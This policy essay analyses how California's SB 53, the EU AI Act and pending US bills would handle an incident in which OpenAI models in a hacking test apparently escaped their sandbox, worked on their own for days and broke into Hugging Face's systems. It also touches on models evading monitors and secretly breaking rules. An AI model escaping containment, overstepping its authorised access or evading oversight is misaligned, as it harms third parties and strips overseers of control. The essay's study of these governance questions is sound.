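In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

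Whether an event is a critical safety incident under SB 53 depends mostly on harm. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk materializing. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no one has suggested that the damage came near the law's $1 billion threshold.

The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developers, and it doesn't require any injury. It excludes behavior only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and had not asked the models to escape or to attack another company. The state had a better argument that the behavior wasn't "deceptive",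 because a model that exploits a flaw in its developer's software has defeated a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. A model that also disguised its activity from OpenAI's monitors would have been a closer case.

In July, Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong and that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a bill the governor would sign. Pho reported that by September Wiener was calling the choice of the narrower law a mistake and saying Newsom should have accepted the original.

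SB 1047 would have treated the incident differently. It would have required developers to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model engaging in behavior that no user had requested. OpenAI might have disputed whether the break-in increased the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage, but the lack of injuries would not by itself have exempted the incident from reporting.

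The narrow threshold also limits what the state can learn about release decisions. An escape without casualties is an early sign, before anyone is hurt, that a developer has misjudged its model or its safeguards. KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such containment failures, and that other developers' silence doesn't mean they have had none. No law then in force required developers to disclose them publicly.

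Officials responded by means other than SB 53. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was secure and isolated. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, argued later that month that the law should go further. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. LAist (2026) reported that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

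### Whether the incident should have stopped development

OpenAI had classed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, as High in hacking under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that several safety specialists thought the models had gone beyond that level. When a model becomes Critical in hacking, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

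Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the definition, but noted a possible counterargument. The definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones these models exploited may not have included the most severe. This counterargument applies to only half of the definition, because a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack wasn't novel or that the target wasn't well defended.

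OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish the results. It later judged that Sol had not reached Critical and that its next model, Astra, had.

The models also reportedly worked on their own for days, which is relevant to the February dispute. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that OpenAI could no longer say its models lacked long-range autonomy. But by July, OpenAI had its new governance framework. The framework defines its top hacking tier in almost the same words as Critical, but OpenAI does not promise to halt development when a model reaches that tier. It says it may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable. California would therefore have had difficulty enforcing the stricter promise to halt, even if everyone had agreed that the models were Critical.

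### Reporting the incident in Europe

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that EU law required OpenAI to report the incident. They note that OpenAI did disclose the events to the AI Office, and add that future incidents may not be reportable.

The Act's definition of a serious incident suggests why. It covers incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The fundamental rights category is much broader than anything in SB 53. It could cover unauthorized access to personal data, for example, which a company like Hugging Face holds for many users. But a model that escaped to an empty server might cause none of these harms, even though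 its developer would have lost control of it just as completely.

It probably also helped that Sol was already on the market. If only an unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not yet apply.

Deadlines are another weakness. Signatories to the Code are expected to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and one that never learns of its model's involvement has no deadline. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

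### What an incident should do to an earlier verdict

Separately from incident reporting, Measure 7.6 of the Code, on updating Model Reports, covers whether an earlier decision to accept a risk still holds after an incident. It applies more widely than the reporting duty, because a near miss can also undermine the justification for accepting a risk. A model on an empty server could be a near miss that obliges its developer to reconsider the risk, even if the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident.

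OpenAI's governance framework includes part of this duty. It lists a serious incident as one example of what could require an update, but doesn't mention near misses or incidents involving other companies' models.

How far a single event should move a verdict depends on what the verdict assumed. Suppose a developer accepted a risk partly because it put the yearly chance of a model escaping from a test and attacking an outsider at 1 in 100. It was 90 percent sure of this figure, and it gave a 10 percent chance to its test environment being so weak that the true figure was 1 in 2. Then a model escapes and attacks someone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the environment is weak becomes

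(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

The developer should now consider a weak environment much more likely than a strong one. Unless it fixes the environment, its estimate of the yearly risk, averaged over the two possibilities, rises from about 6 percent to about 43 percent. An event can overturn a verdict that treated it as very unlikely, even if the event hurts no one.

A new assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to revisit several parts of the justification. If OpenAI had placed the model in a tier because it thought the model could not carry out such an attack, it would have had to reconsider that placement. If it had estimated the probability of loss of control from test runs in which the models behaved well, the estimate was probably too low, since the models had attacked a company that nobody told them to attack. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's protections for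 the test, so the incident provided little evidence about how well they worked in the public version. A verdict that depended mainly on those protections could still have been justified.

But it should have remained in place, with a wider safety margin and a new condition for failure, such as the public version attacking any system without its user's authorization. OpenAI would also have to count its own testing as a source of risk, because switching off a model's safeguards to measure its dangerous capabilities creates some of the danger being measured.

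OpenAI did not owe the AI Office a Model Report on the unreleased model until release, so it had nothing to update under Measure 7.6. The Code's ban on proceeding when the risk is unacceptable could still have applied if OpenAI planned to sell the model in Europe, but the AI Office would have had no written justification to compare with what had happened.

The Code's examples include incidents involving similar models, so other signatories whose models had comparable hacking skills should also have asked whether their own test environments would have contained those models. The nearest public example of a developer revising a verdict in this way is Anthropic's decision in August to raise its misalignment rating after its models gained unauthorized access in cybersecurity tests.

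### The Commission's powers since August 2

The break-in happened in July, when the Act's duties already applied to OpenAI but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them under four articles of the Act.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a provider must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. For a signatory, that could include the evidence behind an acceptance determination. Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

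Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. California's Attorney General has no comparable power under SB 53.

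Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a corrective measure. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes a fine, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

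These fines are much larger than California's. Gallagher wrote in the spring that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. Three percent of that is $600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz's remark that he wouldn't delay a release by a day to avoid California's fine therefore does not apply in Europe.

No article lets the Commission reject an acceptance determination directly. It would have to do so indirectly, by finding that a provider had failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55, or by evaluating the model and asking the provider to take measures. For example, a signatory might rate its loss-of-control risk acceptable because its model evades monitors in only 5 percent of attempts, while experts appointed by the AI Office measure 40 percent. The Commission could then ask for stronger monitoring without ruling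 on what rate is acceptable. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it for refusing.

The powers would also have helped in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The AI Office could have asked how OpenAI tested for long-range autonomy and then run its own tests. It would not have needed to decide what OpenAI meant by an ambiguous sentence in its framework, because the Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk regardless of how their frameworks are worded.

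### The first requests

On August 24, three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not as simple as their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He had found the AI Office very cooperative until then.

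He infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects every provider to have checked whether its models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk, prepared its documentation, and appointed a representative. Each provider should also have signed the Code or found another way to comply with each of its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

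Much of this checks whether providers have the required documents, which is a sensible starting point for a new regulator. The Article 55 questions bear more directly on the release verdict, since a signatory to the Code would naturally answer them by citing its Model Reports. They also apply to companies that haven't signed, which can't rely on the Code for their answers.

Mätzler lists other channels for evidence that the AI Office has meanwhile opened: a complaint tool, a tool for whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. A contractor who isn't covered by SB 53's whistleblower rules, but knew that a published test result was wrong, could now report it to the AI Office. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

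By early December the requests had led to no publicly known finding, corrective measure or fine. No regulator in Europe or California is publicly known to have rejected a developer's conclusion that a model was safe enough to release. SB 53 doesn't require developers to reach such a conclusion, so California's Attorney General could challenge one only if the developer had broken its framework or made a false statement. In Europe, the AI Office could object to a developer's conclusion in a structured dialogue, and the developer could then add a safeguard or postpone a launch without either of them announcing why.

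## Laws and bills that would have others check or approve the verdict

No law in force in the EU or the United States requires anyone outside the developer to agree that a model is safe enough to release. Lawmakers tried to change this in 2026 with measures that differ in how far they would move the decision away from the developer. The least demanding laws, like SB 53, only require the developer to disclose what it found. The EU Code also requires a signatory to determine that the risk is acceptable. A stricter law would require an outsider to audit that determination, and the strictest would require government approval before release.

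Some bills would let a government block a release but would not require developers to get its approval first. The difference between blocking and approval matters most when the reviewing agency is short of staff. Suppose ten models are ready for release and the agency has time to examine four. Developers could release the other six unexamined if the agency can only block releases, but they would have to wait if they need its approval.

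### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard close to the one in SB 1047. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human involvement.

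Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and replaced most of the act's text with language modeled on SB 53. Developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Like SB 53, the amended act lists evasion of control by a model as a possible route to catastrophe but doesn't mention misalignment. Developers will still judge their own models. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governors of both states have now rejected such a ban, Newsom by veto and Hochul through the amendments.

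The Illinois legislature passed a frontier AI law in the spring of 2026, shortly before the federal draft in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bailey's AEI report groups the Illinois law with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, frameworks and incident reporting, so it too seems to leave the verdict with the developer. Illinois laws passed in the spring normally take effect the following January 1.

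Illinois apparently does not require outsiders to test models. In December, Mendelsohn (2026) wrote in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that Massachusetts could be the first state to do so. That claim doesn't rule out a lesser duty in Illinois to audit whether a company has followed its own framework.

The Massachusetts Senate voted on July 24 to require that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version of that bill omits it. Negotiators from the two chambers had not reached agreement by early December. The provision will lapse with the session unless they agree by January 5 on a text that keeps it.

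The auditor laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, are weaker because independent verification is voluntary, as Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) nonetheless describes them as "imposing" a framework like those of Connecticut and Virginia.

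### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that the override made it harmful on balance. A Senate draft in September combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

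If a federal law had displaced SB 53 without imposing a similar duty to follow published frameworks, OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with an unacceptable risk would have become voluntary again in the United States.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main bills of December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them because the current Congress ends in early January.

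Obernolte and Trahan introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July, and Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, most of the duties in the July version fell on companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill would have covered a laboratory with small sales and very large training costs, which would escape most of SB 53 because that law requires $500 million in revenue. Covered companies would have had to publish a framework and undergo an independent audit every year. Under the House bill *The FRONTIER Act*, government-licensed verifiers would also have assessed whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate.

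That outside check applies more to the framework than to each release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the July bill let developers weigh the costs and benefits themselves and decide whether to deploy a high-risk model. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

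The July version addressed loss of control more directly than SB 53 does. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, without mentioning death or injury. It also lists a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, under conditions much like California's. Under that definition, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

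**The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced this bill on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The administration had started with a voluntary process, under a June executive order that asked developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

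Schiff's reasons include the risk of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", which he warned of in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published in September. An older approval bill was more explicit about misaligned behavior. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to keep advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy program. The bill's text on congress.wiki lists "scheming behaviors" and self-replication among the test findings the department would have had to analyze when planning permanent rules.

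The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An internal model such as Anthropic's "Model 2" would need testing, although it might fall outside the EU Code's bar on proceeding.

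The draft also comes closest to making control over models a condition of developing them. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, whether the cause was misalignment or simple error, so nobody would have to prove which it was.

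The three bills would treat the invented company described earlier differently. Its model secretly broke rules in 0.4 percent of audited runs, and its framework set no limit on rule-breaking. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could call the framework inadequate, but could not point to a federal limit that the model had exceeded. Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied. Under the SAFE AI Act, if the government had set a limit of 0.1 percent, the model would fail regardless of what the company's framework allowed.

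### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers have had little time and limited access, which weakens the evidence for their verdicts. METR, for example, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. On November 27, 2026, the EU's AI Office invited experts to a workshop on a more thorough method, which it calls embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

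The access under discussion includes monitoring systems, incident records and logs of a model's use inside the company. This access could be especially valuable for judging misalignment. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test, but the logs record what it did on real tasks for the company's staff. An embedded evaluator could also learn about audits the company ran but left out of its report.

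The AI Office has not yet decided who would qualify, how long evaluators should stay, or what they could publish if the developer objected. It will discuss these questions in January 2027. The invitation creates no duty, but the Code already normally requires independent evaluators with adequate access, so the AI Office could later use the results to argue that a ten-day visit is not enough. The signatory would still decide whether the risks are acceptable.

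In the United States, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A California bill called the Assure Act would place third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). The bill would also let state officials stop a model's training in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

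The Assure Act would revive the audits that legislators cut from SB 53 and add an emergency power to stop training runs, which neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 gave state officials. That power matters for loss of control because a capable model could do harm inside the company before anyone wrote a release verdict. Auditors inside a company would take the verdict away from it only if their objection could delay a release.

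| Measure | Who would judge the release | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as amended | Developer | Developer's framework | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer's framework | Enacted |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Developer, after independent tests | Tests for catastrophic risk | In negotiation between the chambers |
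| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developer, with outside verifiers; government may block | No binding federal safety standard | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test; Commerce Secretary may block | Set by the government | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Government, after independent tests | Federal approval | Introduced |
| Assure Act | Auditors check; state may halt training | An emergency, for a halt | Newly introduced |
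| EU embedded evaluations | Developer, with better-informed evaluators | Developer's criteria under the Code | Workshop planned |

### Whether an outsider should decide

A developer earns the revenue from a release, while the public bears most of the harm if the verdict is wrong. When Rep. Sara Jacobs and her colleagues announced their outline for AI safety legislation, she said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, concluded that "the government, not AI companies" should set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

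The events of 2026 support outside review, because OpenAI both wrote and applied the standards in the disputes over Astra and GPT-5.3-Codex. An outside judge might have reached the same conclusions, but would have had less reason to favor them.

Opponents of outside approval can argue that no one yet knows how to measure these risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that audits and evaluations of severe risks depend on methods that don't yet exist. The "evidence dilemma" that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe also applies here.

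A hypothetical example shows how serious the measurement problem could be. Suppose 10 of every 200 new models pose an unacceptable risk, and a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 19 of the 190 acceptable models. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would block 27, of which 19, or 70 percent, would be acceptable. Companies would soon have many examples of harmless models that the government had blocked.

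But a developer that uses the same test faces the same errors. Someone has to decide what to do with the 27 flagged models, and the developer has the most to gain from releasing them. Immature science is a reason to keep a fixed score out of a statute, but not a reason to leave that decision to the developer. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", which would be easier if an agency set the standards and could revise them.

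Delay is a stronger objection to approval than to audits. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. A regulator that took 30 days over each and reviewed one at a time would have needed about thirteen weeks, even with no other company's models to review. Delay can also keep a worse model in use. If Astra had been delayed by a month, people would have relied for another month on GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved worse in OpenAI's tests. But Astra was also better at hacking, so a regulator might reasonably have wanted that month.

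Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. If the act became law in July 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until January 2029.

Governments may also lack the expert staff to judge well. A commentary on the July bill, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the June draft had authorized $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts, whereas the July bill did little more than define the new official's post. The commentary also describes CAISI as under-resourced and short of talent. Approval from such an office could be worse than none if the public took it as proof of safety.

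The companies might also gain too much influence over whoever judges them, which economists call regulatory capture. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls".

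Anthropic's draft bill names loss of control, but the word "imminent" could exclude most of the cases that matter. If a model had a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing a thousand people, the risk would be foreseeable, but the government might not be able to show that the deaths were imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had openly advocated since June.

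The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would prevent outright bribes, but a developer could still hire a more agreeable evaluator the following year, which would give an evaluator with few clients a reason to be lenient.

Companies have also discussed creating their own standards body to test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is funded by them. Such a body could probably hire better testers than a government office, but it would have the same conflict of interest that led ARI and its allies to ask for government standards.

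Audits are easier to defend than approval for now. An embedded auditor can find a broken test or an omitted result even if nobody agrees on how much risk is acceptable. A government with the power to block releases could then act on the worst findings without reviewing every model. A regulator could limit developers' influence over auditors by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff as evaluators so that developers couldn't choose their own, but CAISI would then have to compete for staff with the companies being evaluated.
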